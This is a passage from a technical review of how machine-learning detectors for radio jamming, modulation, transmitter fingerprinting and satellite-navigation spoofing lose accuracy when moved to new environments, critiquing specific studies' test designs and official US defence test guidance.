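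Each sample contains nine measurements of signal strength, measurement count and SNR. The researchers expanded these into about 423 features and trained ten models on them, five conventional classifiers and five neural networks that read ten consecutive samples at a time. The statistical detector uses the nine measurements directly. It looks for readings far from the recent norm, for missing or abruptly changing measurement counts, and for sudden jumps in signal. For the first check it calculates

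z = 0.6745 × |reading − median| / MAD

where MAD is the median distance of nearby readings from their own median. A z above 3 raises a flag. The detector combines the three checks by a weighted vote, except that a flag from the count check is enough by itself.

In the within-log test, each model was trained on the first 70% of a log and, by default, given its final test on the last 15%. In the held-out test, it was trained on seven logs and tested on all of the eighth.

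The best conventional classifier's recall fell to 0.29 on the recording Log 7 in the within-log test, which did not involve a move to a new site. The recovery to 0.98 comes from the held-out test.

Gopal and colleagues credit the recovery to more varied training data. That may be right, but the amount of training data and the test set also changed. The seven logs supplied about 98,000 training samples, compared with 7,700 from Log 7 alone. Two-thirds of the 98,000 came from Log 8, the 18-hour recording with matching jammer settings. The test data grew from roughly the last half-hour to all three hours. Gopal and colleagues don't report a run trained on the other six logs without Log 8, which would have helped show whether the recovery came from varied data or from one closely matching log.

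On Log 8, by contrast, the best conventional classifier's F1-score fell from 0.99 in the within-log test to 0.89 when it trained on the other seven logs. Those seven logs contain 44,254 samples, slightly fewer than the 45,600 or so in the first 70% of Log 8, although the paper describes the result as a failure despite a much larger training set. The similar sample counts strengthen the case for coverage, because the score fell even though the amount of data barely changed. It is less clear which conditions the other logs lacked. Log 7 matches Log 8 on every listed setting except length, so the missing conditions may be ones that nobody recorded.

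The reported scores are somewhat too high because the researchers used the test data to choose which models to report. For each log, they give results for the conventional classifier and the neural network with the highest F1-scores, each chosen from five. If five models each have a true score of 0.90 and a typical measurement error of 0.03, the best will appear to score about 0.935 on average. The effect on the study's overall means seems small, since the random forest, a conventional method, alone averaged 0.96 in the held-out tests, while the log-by-log winners averaged 0.962. But the support vector machine, another conventional method, averaged 0.20, so a developer who had chosen it beforehand would have had no useful detector. Selection does not explain the failure on Log 7, since the 0.29 came from the classifier with the highest F1-score of the five.

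The statistical detector also had advantages it would lack in the field. Its 50-sample window is centred on the reading being checked, so about half the samples come after that reading. Logs 7 and 8 contain roughly one sample per second, so a live version of this check would have to wait about 25 seconds, and many of the logs' 10-to-30-second jamming bursts would be over by then. The check for sudden jumps compares each change with the full range of the signal, which may also be unknown until the recording ends. The check for empty measurement intervals can raise an alarm at once, but the paper does not report its recall separately. The detector's recall of 0.96 on Log 7 therefore does not show that a live version would have caught the jamming in time.

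The untuned version of the detector is supposed to need no labelled data, but Gopal and colleagues tried three ways of combining the checks and kept the one that did best across their tests, so the labels had some influence on the design. A second version tunes its settings on the "available labeled logs", and the paper does not state that the log under test was left out. This version's mean F1 of 0.962 equals that of the best conventional classifiers, which were tested on logs left out of their training. The tie therefore probably makes the statistical detector look better than it is.

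### Why environments count more than samples

The study contains 109,329 samples, but its scores are less precise than that count suggests. Samples from the same log share a testbed, a jammer setting and many other conditions, so a model that fails on one is likely to fail on its neighbours.

Suppose a better study tested a detector in eight independent environments, and the detector met a preset standard, such as a recall of at least 0.9, in all of them. If the true chance of failure in a new environment is p, the chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − p)⁸, which equals 5% when p is about 0.31. Eight successes out of eight therefore still allow a failure rate of up to about 31% at 95% confidence. A single failure among the eight would raise that upper limit to about 47%. The detector would have to succeed in 59 out of 59 environments to bring the limit below 5%.

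More samples from the same places barely help. If each environment supplies m samples, and the results of any two samples from the same environment have a correlation of ρ, then n samples are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Eight environments with 10,000 samples each and a correlation of 0.1 give 80,000 samples that are worth about 80. Recording twice as long in each place leaves the value at about 80, while doubling the number of places raises it to about 160.

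Even the 31% is optimistic in war, because the calculation assumes that future environments come from the same population as the tested ones, while an opponent will look for environments in which the detector fails. Testers therefore need to play the opponent and search for failures, in addition to sampling environments at random.

### Official test guidance

US Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 calls for an independent test set that developers never see. The set must share no examples with the development data, and it must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Testers should enlarge it over time. The manual also requires plans for detecting changes in the data after deployment and deciding which changes trigger new tests.

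A random split could put neighbouring stretches of one recording in both the training and test sets and still meet the manual's ban on shared examples, because the stretches are technically different examples. The requirement for unfamiliar examples should prevent this, but the manual does not specify how many are needed, how unfamiliar they must be, or how many environments they must come from. A careful test team would specify these in its plan and withhold whole recordings or sites from training. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, which leaves out many systems that learn to control vehicles.

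The two guidebooks cover earlier stages of testing and are advisory. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends that testers keep monitoring a model after deployment, because opponents respond to tactics and missions change. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that even a software update to a sensor can shift its data. A system that passed its test before such an update has not been tested in its current form.

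The Pentagon has been losing some of the staff it needs to carry out the guidance. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts at DOT&E, the department's operational test office, and that they included many of the officers who assess individual weapons. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026. The department's January 2026 AI strategy gives priority to speed, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). Demanding held-out tests are an obvious thing to cut when time and staff are short, though none of this proves that any particular test was poor.

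### What digital twins and ranges add

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real system that engineers update to match the original. *Using Digital Twins to Tame the Testing of AI/ML Systems* (Zurn and Arndt, 2023) proposes a design for a digital twin of a receiver that uses machine learning to identify radars, but reports no test results from it.

The twin's main advantage is that it can cover many conditions. It simulates radar signals, background transmissions and the effects of terrain, and it can run faster than real time. At 100 times real speed, for example, generating 25 hours of signals would take 15 minutes. Testers can also feed inputs directly to one learned component to see whether it caused an error or received a bad input from an earlier stage. A twin also makes it practical to train an in-domain reference model for every jammer setting, which is impossible with wartime recordings.

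The analogue hardware between the antenna and the converter is the hard part to simulate. Zurn and Arndt's design bypasses this hardware when it feeds digital signals to the twin, so effects such as amplifier distortion are missing unless engineers add them artificially. Their hybrid approach trains learned components on the twin, then feeds them real radio signals through a physical receiver in the laboratory. The physical receiver is more realistic but runs only in real time.

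If developers use the same digital twin to produce both training and test data, the test resembles a random split of one dataset. Any effect missing from the twin is missing from both sets, so a model can pass the test without handling it. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems suggests using principal component analysis to check whether synthetic and real data vary along the same main directions. A mismatch points to a flaw in the simulation, but a match is weaker evidence that the simulation is sound, because a learned model may rely on a small detail that contributes little to the overall variation.

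Test ranges provide real signal propagation, real receivers and logs of each transmitter's activity. Zurn and Arndt propose recording the signals that reach the receiver on a range, replaying them through the twin and comparing the two sets of results. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems bases its whole test process on this kind of comparison. Testers run many cheap simulations to find the conditions in which a system begins to perform poorly, then run their few realistic tests under those conditions. If the results differ, they correct the simulation and run it again. Under the guidebook, simulation may complement live tests but not replace them.

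Agreement with range data supports the twin only near the conditions tested. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems cautions that existing validation methods cannot extend to regions with no live data if the system's behaviour there may be highly nonlinear. Strong jamming is likely to be one of these regions. A twin that matches a receiver at 20 dB of jamming may be badly wrong at 40 dB, where the real amplifier saturates. Ranges cannot fill all such gaps, partly because access to live jamming is limited and partly because their equipment lags behind the threat. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* calls for significant and sustained investment in imitating threats that use AI and the electromagnetic spectrum.

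GAO has recommended that Pentagon policy require iterative testing with digital twins. Zurn and Arndt cite a 2022 review in which about 7% of the programmes under DOT&E's oversight had built a twin or planned to, and none had used one for operational testing. Their own example, a passive receiver, is comparatively easy to model because it does not affect what the enemy transmits next. A twin of a jammer would also have to predict how the enemy radar responds to being jammed.

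## Radio signal classifiers trained on simulated data

Modulation classifiers are a good test of simulated data because researchers have trained many of them on simulated signals and tried some of these on real ones. They are useful in electronic warfare support because a signal's modulation narrows down what equipment could have sent it and determines how software can extract its data.

A digital transmitter sends a series of symbols, each a point from a fixed set of (I, Q) values called a constellation. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) uses two opposite points, quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) uses the four corners of a square, and 16-QAM uses a four-by-four grid. The classifier must identify the constellation from a short sequence of IQ samples, often 1,024.

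Early deep-learning work moved the field towards raw samples. *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (2016) compared networks that read the samples directly with classifiers that used 32 expert-designed statistics. Such networks need a lot of labelled data, which researchers got from the RadioML datasets. According to *HFEMCNet* (2026), the 2016 versions were made by encoding text by Shakespeare with the software toolkit GNU Radio, then adding simulated noise, fading and reflections. The 2018 version has 24 modulations and more than 2.5 million examples.

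DeepSig, the company that distributes RadioML, now offers it for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to make new datasets from real signals. Many researchers still use RadioML. *HFEMCNet*, for example, presents a new classifier and evaluates it on three versions of RadioML.

### What a network can learn by mistake

Training strengthens a network's reliance on any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that exist only in the simulator. If a simulator always produces eight samples per symbol, the network can learn to look for a change at every eighth sample, which will not work on a real transmitter whose symbols last eleven samples. Transmitters also use a filter to smooth the jumps between symbols. If the simulator has only one such filter, the network can learn the curves that filter produces between constellation points instead of the points themselves.

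A network can also learn the wrong noise characteristics from simulated data. Simulated noise usually has equal power at all frequencies, but a real receiver often filters out noise outside the signal's frequency band, which makes neighbouring noise samples correlated.

Normalization causes a problem specific to jamming. Software commonly rescales each stretch of samples to a total power of 1. In the earlier listening-post example, the jammer was ten times as powerful as the drone's signal. After rescaling, the drone's signal has only 9% of the total power, and its amplitude is about 30% of what it would be without the jammer. Its constellation points are therefore closer to the centre than those in a network's training data if the network was trained on unjammed signals. This mismatch adds to the errors caused by the jammer's own waveform.

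Snoap, Popescu and Spooner (2023), in *On Deep Learning Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals Using Raw I/Q Data*, showed that a change of dataset alone can make a classifier fail. They trained two networks on RadioML 2018 and tested them on an independently simulated dataset. The networks were right about 20% of the time at every SNR, while guessing among the six modulations the datasets share would give 17%. Networks trained on the other dataset did better on RadioML, reaching 50 to 60% at higher SNRs. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned peculiarities of their training data.

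### What hardware and propagation do to the samples

The effects that simple simulators leave out change IQ samples in different ways:

| Effect | Cause | Change in the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier frequency offset | Transmitter and receiver oscillators run at slightly different frequencies | The constellation rotates steadily |
| Phase noise | An oscillator's phase jitters | Each point spreads along an arc |
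| Sample-rate offset | The two clocks run at different speeds | The signal stretches or shrinks in time |
| IQ imbalance | The I and Q circuits have unequal gain or the wrong phase difference | A square constellation becomes a rectangle or a slanted parallelogram |
| Amplifier saturation | The amplifier cannot reproduce strong peaks | The outermost points move inwards |
| Multipath | Reflections arrive late | Echoes of earlier symbols split each point into a cluster |

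*Sub-6 GHz Over-the-Air AMC via Curriculum Fine-Tuned CNN-Transformers* (Safak, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) shows some of these changes. QPSK appeared as four tight clusters when a cable synchronized the transmitter and receiver. When the researchers removed the cable, changed the frequency and pointed the antennas slightly away from each other, the clusters widened, rotated and began to overlap.

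A change in carrier frequency offset alone can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. The offset multiplies sample number n by e^(i2πfn), where f is the offset as a fraction of the sample rate. *Deep-Learning-Based Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals Using Capsule Networks and Cyclic Cumulants* (Snoap, Popescu and colleagues, 2023) compared two simulated datasets that differed mainly in this offset. In the first, f was at most 0.001, so the constellation took at least 1,000 samples to turn once. In the second, f was between 0.01 and 0.02, so it turned once every 50 to 100 samples. A network trained on the first dataset scored 97.5% on new signals from that dataset and 23.7% on the second. Guessing among the eight modulations would give 12.5%. Swapping the datasets gave almost the same result.

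This failure is easy to repair once developers know about it. *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments* (2020) reports that a network recovered good accuracy at large offsets after a few more rounds of training on examples that included them. It is harder to find all the effects that matter before the classifier is in use.

### The CorteXforge experiment

*CorteXforge* (Joly, Cardoso and Gorce, October 2026) measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it moves from simulation to real radios. The software, also called CorteXforge, turns a written scenario into transmissions on a radio testbed in Lyon and labels the recordings automatically. The French defence ministry's innovation agency funded the work.

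The researchers used it to record a dataset called ModForge, with nearly three million examples of the same 24 modulations as RadioML 2018. Four programmable radios took turns, with three transmitting and one receiving. Each example had 1,024 samples, as in RadioML, and the researchers normalized both datasets the same way.

A convolutional network trained on 70% of RadioML reached 61.4% accuracy on a random 15% of the same dataset. The same network, unchanged, reached 23.2% on ModForge. Guessing would give about 4%, so the network had learned something useful, but it assigned many different modulations to the same few classes.

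The two averages are hard to compare because the datasets may contain different mixes of SNR levels. RadioML has equal numbers of examples at each level from −20 to 30 dB, and at the lowest levels the noise is too strong for any classifier to identify the modulation. If ModForge consisted mostly of signals that noisy, its average would be low even without distribution shift.

Noise is unlikely to explain most of the loss. On RadioML, accuracy rose with SNR and passed 90% for the clearest signals, but on ModForge it did not rise steadily. If noise were the main cause, accuracy on the clearest ModForge signals should have been nearly as high as on the clearest RadioML signals.

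The SNR scales also differ: Joly and colleagues counted only the noise within the signal's frequency band, whereas RadioML's scale includes noise across the whole sampled band, according to Snoap and colleagues. A ModForge signal labelled 10 dB may therefore be noisier than a RadioML signal with the same label. This difference would shift the accuracy curve along the SNR axis, but it would not explain why accuracy does not rise with SNR.

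It is also uncertain whether the training data were purely simulated. Joly and colleagues classify RadioML 2018 as synthetic, while *HFEMCNet* describes it as a mixture of simulated and over-the-air signals. If *HFEMCNet* is right, some training on real radio signals did not prepare the network for these radios.

#### Fine-tuning on real recordings

The researchers then continued training the RadioML network on between 0.1% and 100% of ModForge's training set, and compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same recordings. The RadioML network did at least as well at every training set size, and its advantage was clearest when there were few real recordings. If the four receivers recorded similar amounts, 0.1% is about 1,900 examples, or 80 per modulation.

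Simulated data therefore seem useful for the first stage of training. Training still requires correctly labelled recordings from the target domain, which are hard to get from a battlefield, though easy to make on a testbed.

For the fine-tuning tests, the researchers held out all recordings from one receiver. This is a better test than a random split, but all four radios also served as transmitters, so the training set includes signals sent by the held-out radio. All the recordings were made in the same 180-square-metre shielded room, with stationary radios and almost no outside interference. The fall to 23.2% therefore measures the effect of moving from simulation to a real environment with little interference. The experiment does not show how much further hostile jamming would reduce accuracy.

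#### Real signals are not the obstacle by themselves

A network can classify real signals well when its training data match them. Safak and colleagues trained a network on 32 modulations over a synchronized link, then fine-tuned and tested it at each of five distances between 25 and 75 cm. It scored between 91.8% and 93.7%. Training and testing used the same link, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the network would perform at a new site.

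Some of the remaining errors came from the labels. The dataset lists QPSK and 4-QAM as separate classes, although they have the same constellation. At 25 cm, the network misclassified 4,282 of 6,000 QPSK examples as 4-QAM. If two of 32 equally common classes are identical, any classifier will lose about three percentage points of accuracy, regardless of its training data.

Testing on more simulated data can also hide how much worse a classifier does on real signals. *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition*, an underwater sonar study, tested a network called IQFormer on several shifts separately. The network scored 94.0% in simulated tests that matched the training conditions. With SNR in the same range, it scored 91.1% in simulated waters that were absent from training and 90.7% on unfamiliar carrier frequencies and symbol rates. In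 two real sea trials, it scored 71.0% and 63.8%. Unless the real recordings were much noisier, most of the loss did not show up in the held-out simulations. Sound in shallow water behaves differently from radio, so these figures do not apply to radio classifiers, but a radio developer who tests only on simulated environments could underestimate the loss in the same way.

### When simulated training works

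Scholl got much better results from simulated training data in *RF Signal Classification with Synthetic Training Data and its Real-World Performance* (2022). He trained networks to recognize 20 types of shortwave transmission, such as Morse code, weather fax and radioteletype. He started with clean signals, added one simulated effect at a time, and tested the networks trained on each version of the data on real signals from a receiver in the Netherlands.

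Even the networks trained on clean signals were over 40% accurate, compared with 5% for guessing. Adding random frequency offsets of up to 250 Hz greatly improved accuracy. A wide range of noise levels, a receiver filter and fading also helped. Random phase, clock errors and bursts of impulsive noise made little difference. With the full set of effects and no real training data, accuracy reached 95% on strong signals.

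The task probably explains part of the difference from CorteXforge. Scholl's signal types differ in bandwidth, symbol rate and structure as well as modulation, so a network has more features to use. But his result also suggests that variety matters more than exact realism, because three quite different sets of fading models gave almost the same accuracy, while leaving out fading reduced it.

Henneke and Kurth (2025), in *Approaching Domain Generalization with Embeddings for Robust Discrimination and Recognition*, made the simulated training data more varied by inventing 1,000 random radio protocols. They trained a network to tell these apart, then used it to judge whether pairs of real signals were of the same type. The test covered 18 real types, mostly drone control and video links. With the threshold set to allow one false match per 10,000 mismatched pairs, the network found about 58%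 of the true matches, compared with 12% using older statistical features and 24% using features based on repeating patterns in the signal.

The result is encouraging for grouping previously unseen signals at a listening post. But the original recordings were all clear, with SNRs above 23 dB. The researchers had also separated each burst and matched its sample rate to its signal type, which a jammed receiver would have to do before it could group the signals.

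Training on input features that a shift affects less can also help. In the carrier-offset study, Snoap and colleagues trained a second network on cyclic cumulants, statistics that describe how products of a signal's samples repeat over time. A frequency offset changes where these repetitions appear in the spectrum but not how strong they are. This network scored 92.3% on its own dataset and 93.1% on the one with different offsets. Its accuracy in matched conditions was about five points lower than that of the first network, which lost more than seventy points after the shift.

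The cumulants require much more data per decision. Each calculation used 32,768 samples and took 0.1 to 0.18 seconds on a laptop. Both datasets were simulated without reflections, which can distort cumulants. The researchers cite earlier evidence that cumulants tolerate overlapping signals, but did not test the cumulants under jamming.

### Identifying individual transmitters

Two drones of the same model use the same modulation, but small manufacturing differences leave traces in their signals. Transmitter fingerprinting, also called specific emitter identification, uses these traces to recognize an individual device. The listening post could use it to check whether today's drone is the one that flew yesterday, or whether an unfamiliar radio is imitating a friendly one.

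The difficulty is that every recording also contains traces of the path and the receiver. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training*, write the received signal as

x = g(h(f(s)))

where s is the intended signal, f is the transmitter's distortion, h is the effect of the path, including noise, and g is the receiver's distortion. Only f identifies the device. It is also much the weakest of the clues, according to *Gauge-Invariant Bilinear Deep Unfolding for Cross-Domain Specific Emitter Identification* (2026). That paper puts the transmitter's nonlinear distortion at 25 to 40 dB below the signal, or roughly 300 to 10,000 times weaker, while reflections can be as strong as the signal itself. It cites accuracy losses of 30 to 70% when earlier systems moved to a different day, room or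 radio.

Suppose an analyst records drone A on a cold day and drone B on a warm day. Temperature shifts an oscillator's frequency, so a network can separate the drones by frequency without learning any lasting feature of either. If one station recorded A and another recorded B, the network can learn to recognize the stations instead. Randomly splitting the recordings into training and test sets will not reveal either mistake, because the same temperature and station differences appear in both sets.

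#### Changing the location

Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Dataset and Experimental Testbed for Deep Learning-Based Bluetooth Device Fingerprinting*, removed several false clues before testing the effect of location. They gave 31 boards of the same model the same Bluetooth address, so that a network could not simply read out the identity, and let them warm up before recording. They then trained networks on outdoor recordings with the boards 1 metre from the receiver and tested them there and at three other positions. One convolutional network produced these scores:

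| Distance from receiver | Accuracy on raw IQ samples | Accuracy on phase changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m (training position) | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 1.5 m | 82.8% | 95.6% |
| 2 m | 96.4% | 98.1% |
| 3 m | 77.9% | 90.7% |

The most likely cause of this is that each position has its own pattern of reflections, and the network had partly learned the pattern at 1 metre. Noise cannot explain much of it, because average SNR was at least 30 dB at every position. Distance alone does not explain it either, since the network did worse at 1.5 metres than at 2 metres.

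The last column uses the change in phase from one sample to the next. A path that delays and weakens the whole signal doesn't affect this measure, because it only adds a constant phase and scales the amplitude. Changing the type of network changed accuracy by only about two points, so the choice of input mattered far more than the choice of model. The phase measure also did best when the researchers switched between two receivers.

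Radio conditions will vary more across a battlefield than over three metres. *Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope* (2026) links the loss of accuracy to measures such as the Rician K-factor, which is the power received directly from the transmitter divided by the power received from reflections. This ratio drops when a drone flies behind a building.

#### Changing the receiver and the day

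Pan and colleagues tested both changes on recordings of six WiFi transmitters. With ordinary training on two receivers, a network identified the transmitter for 59.5% of signals from receivers not used in training, compared with 17% for guessing. With five training receivers, it identified 77.2%. One set of three receivers scored higher (72.4%) than two sets of four (about 70%), so the choice of receivers evidently matters as well as the number.

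These tests used a single day's recordings. On three later days in the same month, the five-receiver network's accuracy on new receivers fell to between 70% and 72%. The two-receiver network scored 60% to 62% on the later days, about the same as on the first. The change of receiver may have already lowered its accuracy so much that the change of day had little further effect. The team's own method, which tries to remove the receiver's effects during training, raised the five-receiver score on the first day from 77.2% to 80.8%.

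The receivers stood at different points in a room, so changing the receiver also changed the signal path. The researchers corrected for the path before training, but some of its effect may remain. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when a unit moves to another station, but they measure the effect of the receiver hardware alone less exactly.

### Radar emitters

Fingerprinting is becoming more useful for identifying radars because their other characteristics are becoming less reliable. Electronic support systems traditionally sort radar pulses by frequency, length and spacing, but a software-defined radar can change all three from one pulse to the next. Fingerprinting relies instead on small flaws in the radar's circuits, which are not easy to change.

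There is much less evidence on whether fingerprints survive a change of receiver for radars than for WiFi and Bluetooth devices. In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a lack of public recordings and release a dataset of their own. The team, which includes researchers from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, used 12 programmable radios from a single production batch to imitate radars. Four receiver channels with different combinations of antennas and amplifiers recorded every pulse simultaneously. The team repeated the recordings the next day, and again after heating the transmitters on a 70 °C hot plate.

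The results published so far cover one receiver channel and one session. The best network's F1-score, averaged over the 12 transmitters, was above 0.98 at an SNR of 25 dB. At 10 dB, it was 0.71 on simple pulses and 0.57 on pulses that sweep across frequencies, and at 0 dB the network did little better than guessing. The network had trained at all these noise levels, so the decline comes mostly from lost information, not distribution shift. If a fingerprint is 25 to 40 dB weaker than the signal, the noise at an SNR of 10 dB is 15 to 30 dB stronger than the fingerprint.

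The experimental setup may have inflated even the score of 0.98. In each session, the team made one four-second recording of each transmitter for each kind of pulse, then split the pulses at random into training and test sets. Any quirk of a recording, such as a slightly different antenna position, would have identified the transmitter. The team also set the transmitters' filters narrower than the sweeping pulses, which exaggerated the differences between devices.

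Tests on the recordings from the second day and the other three channels could show how much of the score is due to the transmitters. White and colleagues leave those tests to future work. Until someone runs them, an air force has little public evidence that a radar fingerprint recorded by one aircraft will work on another.

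## Detecting jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

A navigation monitor has to detect GNSS interference and, ideally, identify its type, so that the vehicle can switch from satellite positioning to an alternative such as inertial sensors or a camera. Researchers have tested these monitors across different places and recordings more often than they have radar fingerprinting systems, so there is better evidence on how distribution shift affects them.

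### Why the signals are easy to disturb

GNSS signals are weak when they reach a receiver because the satellites orbit about 20,000 km up (Zelinka, Kost and Hrúz, 2025, *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*). A transmitter 20 km away is a thousand times closer, so its signal arrives a million times stronger than one sent at the same power from a satellite.

Satellite navigation signals reach the ground weaker than the receiver's own noise. The receiver can still use them because it has a copy of the code each satellite transmits. It multiplies the incoming samples by this code and adds up the results. This step, called correlation, builds up the wanted signal while the noise mostly cancels. A strong jammer adds more energy than correlation can cancel. A spoofer transmits the same code as the satellite, so correlation strengthens the false signal as well.

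Spoofing a satellite navigation receiver takes very little power. When Marata and colleagues recorded spoofing at Jammertest in 2024, the signal began to affect their receiver once the transmitter exceeded 20 dBm (0.1 watts). The receiver's clock then shifted by five hours and its position by more than 250 km.

Receivers report signal quality as C/N₀, the power of the satellite signal divided by the noise power in each hertz of bandwidth. Jamming lowers this ratio by an amount that depends on κ, the overlap between the jammer's spectrum and the signal's. If the receiver's filters let the whole signal through, the formula that Heublein and colleagues use simplifies to

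(C/N₀)_jammed = 1 / [ 1/(C/N₀) + (P_J/P_S) κ ]

where P_J/P_S is the jammer's power divided by the satellite signal's. Extra jamming power does harm only in proportion to the overlap.

Suppose C/N₀ is 45 dB-Hz, a healthy value, and a jamming signal arrives 10,000 times stronger than the satellite signal. If the jammer spreads its power evenly over 20 MHz, κ is about 1/20,000,000 and C/N₀ falls to 33 dB-Hz. If it puts all its power into a tone at the centre of the civilian GPS signal, κ is about 1/1,023,000 and C/N₀ falls to 20 dB-Hz. A receiver that needs 25 dB-Hz would keep working under the broadband jammer and fail under the tone. The formula is an approximation, and Heublein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it leaves out some of the distortions that disrupt a receiver's tracking.

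### What the monitor works with

Many monitors turn IQ samples into a spectrogram, an image that shows signal power with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Software divides the samples into short segments and calculates the power at each frequency in each segment. Without interference, the image is almost uniform. A steady tone adds a straight line, a tone that sweeps across frequencies (a chirp) adds slanted stripes, and noise-like jamming adds a broad band.

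A cheaper monitor uses statistics that the receiver already produces, typically once a second, such as C/N₀, the number of satellites and the gain setting. These statistics can be misleading. *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification* (Heublein, Raichur and colleagues, 2025) reports that jamming in indoor tests reduced the number of visible Galileo satellites but increased the number of GPS and GLONASS satellites. *JaGNet* (2025) reports that under some kinds of jamming the receiver used at most two GPS satellites on average and computed its position mainly from the Chinese BeiDou system.

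The three kinds of attack usually leave different traces:

| Attack | Spectrogram | Receiver statistics | Position and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Lines, stripes or a broad band | C/N₀ falls, and satellites often drop out | Inaccurate, frozen or missing |
| Spoofing | Little to see unless the false signal is strong | C/N₀ can look normal | Drift or jump away from the true values |
| Replay | Little to see at low power, a raised noise level at high power | C/N₀ of the real signals falls as replay power rises | Wrong because the signals arrive late |

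A frozen position is easy to overlook. When the Fraunhofer researchers drove along a German highway with a jammer running in the car, a smartphone beside the jammer kept reporting its last position from before the jamming.

Spoofing is often easier to detect from changes over time. Zelinka and colleagues use each satellite's pseudorange, which is its apparent distance calculated from the signal's travel time. They calculate how much the pseudorange changes at each time step, then how much that change differs from the previous one, which is related to the vehicle's acceleration. A false signal that abruptly moves the computed position produces an apparent acceleration the vehicle could not have had. Their best network was wrong on 0.16% of time steps, but the same simulator generated the training and test attacks, so this result doesn't show how well the network would detect real attacks.

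### Two areas at Jammertest 2025

The best evidence on jamming comes from a study that Heublein and colleagues published in August 2026. They recorded data at two sites, around a community house in the village of Bleik and in an open car park. At each site they used the same two kinds of receiver, a single-antenna module and a four-antenna array. They compared 17 neural network architectures on data from both sites, and most classified the type of interference very accurately.

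They then trained the best architecture on each area separately. These are its accuracies with very weak jammers left out:

| Receiver | Trained on | Tested in Area 1 | Tested in Area 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single antenna | Area 1 | 99.6% | 21.9% |
| Single antenna | Area 2 | 15.7% | 98.1% |
| Single antenna | Both | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| Four antennas | Area 1 | 99.4% | 4.6% |
| Four antennas | Area 2 | 4.3% | 99.3% |
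| Four antennas | Both | 99.4% | 99.0% |

With the weak jammers included, networks trained in one area and tested in another had accuracies from 3.6% to 37.2%. Networks trained in the target area scored 98% or more on the same recordings, so the low accuracy came from a lack of training data from that area, not from receiver failure or information destroyed by the jamming.

#### Which difference mattered

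Much of the drop comes from waveforms found in only one of the areas. With weak jammers included, the four-antenna test set for Area 2 contains 2,663 examples. Of these, 1,798 (68%) are chirps, broadband chirps or triangular sweeps, and no class with any of those names is listed for Area 1. A network trained in Area 1 could therefore score at most 32%, and it scored 17%. Missing classes account for about 67 of the 82 percentage points lost, and other differences for about 15.

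In the test without weak jammers, the four-antenna network labelled 306 of 325 triangular jamming sweeps as spoofing. An operator relying on those labels would look for a false position when the real problem was a jammer.

Some of the errors may be due partly to inconsistent class names. The Area 1 data have a class called "sweep" and the Area 2 data have one called "chirp", although both are tones that move across frequencies. The network labelled 30 of 208 broadband chirps as sweeps, and all 30 counted as errors.

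Missing classes explain less of the failure in the other direction. Networks trained in Area 2 were right at most 16% of the time when tested in Area 1. Area 2 lacked Area 1's replay attacks and sweeps, but most of the transmissions listed for Area 1 were steady tones, noise-like jamming or spoofing, which Area 2 also had. Transmitter power may be one reason for the failure, since much of the jamming in Area 1 came from a 50-watt transmitter, while the jammers in Area 2 used about 3 watts or less, with up to eight transmitters running at once. The surroundings also differed, since buildings in a village reflect signals in ways that an open car park does not.

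The receivers are a less likely cause because both areas had the same kinds of receiver, though their gain settings may have differed. The study changed waveforms, power and surroundings together, so it cannot separate their effects. Testing only the types of interference found in both areas would help separate them.

Training on both areas restored the accuracy, so one network can learn both sets of conditions. But neither area was then held out, so it is unknown how well that network would do in a third. Even the within-area scores may be somewhat too high, because the 80/20 split of each area's recordings may have put neighbouring stretches of the same transmission in both the training and test sets.

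Estimates of the jammer's properties also became less accurate. For a single-antenna network trained in Area 1, the error in bandwidth was 0.2 MHz there and 13.5 MHz in Area 2, while the error in signal strength rose from 0.5 to 8.7 dB. Anyone who used the Area 2 estimates in the C/N₀ formula would badly misjudge the damage to navigation.

#### Training somewhere else entirely

Heublein and colleagues also trained networks on older datasets and tested them on the Jammertest recordings from both areas:

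| Training data, single-antenna receiver unless stated | Accuracy at Jammertest |
|---|---|
| Indoor hall, amplifier 1 | 53.8% |
| Indoor hall, amplifier 2 | 83.2% |
| Indoor hall, amplifier 3 | 57.4% |
| Indoor hall, with repeater | 47.3% |
| Open field | 79.1% |
| Ray-tracing simulation | 37.8% |
| Indoor hall, four antennas | 45.0% |
| Open field, four antennas | 67.0% |

Training on simulated data gave the worst results, as it did for modulation classifiers. Using a different amplifier in the same hall changed accuracy by up to 29 percentage points, and the best indoor training set gave better results than the open-field one. Recording outdoors is evidently not enough if the signal level or receiver gain is wrong. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to map about 310 classes in the indoor data onto the shorter Jammertest list.

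The four-antenna receiver records snapshots only 10 microseconds long, so a pulsed jammer may be off during the whole snapshot. Heublein and colleagues give this as one reason for the receiver's weaker results. If the pulse is not in the samples, the cause is lost information rather than distribution shift, and no training data can fix it.

### Highways, an indoor hall and the Alps

The 2025 Fraunhofer comparison covers more varied surroundings, with recordings from two German highway sites, a 1,320-square-metre hall, a small laboratory, and the Seetal Alps in Austria. The highway stations were meant to catch drivers who carry jammers, which can hide a truck from a satellite-based toll system. The outdoor tests required special permission.

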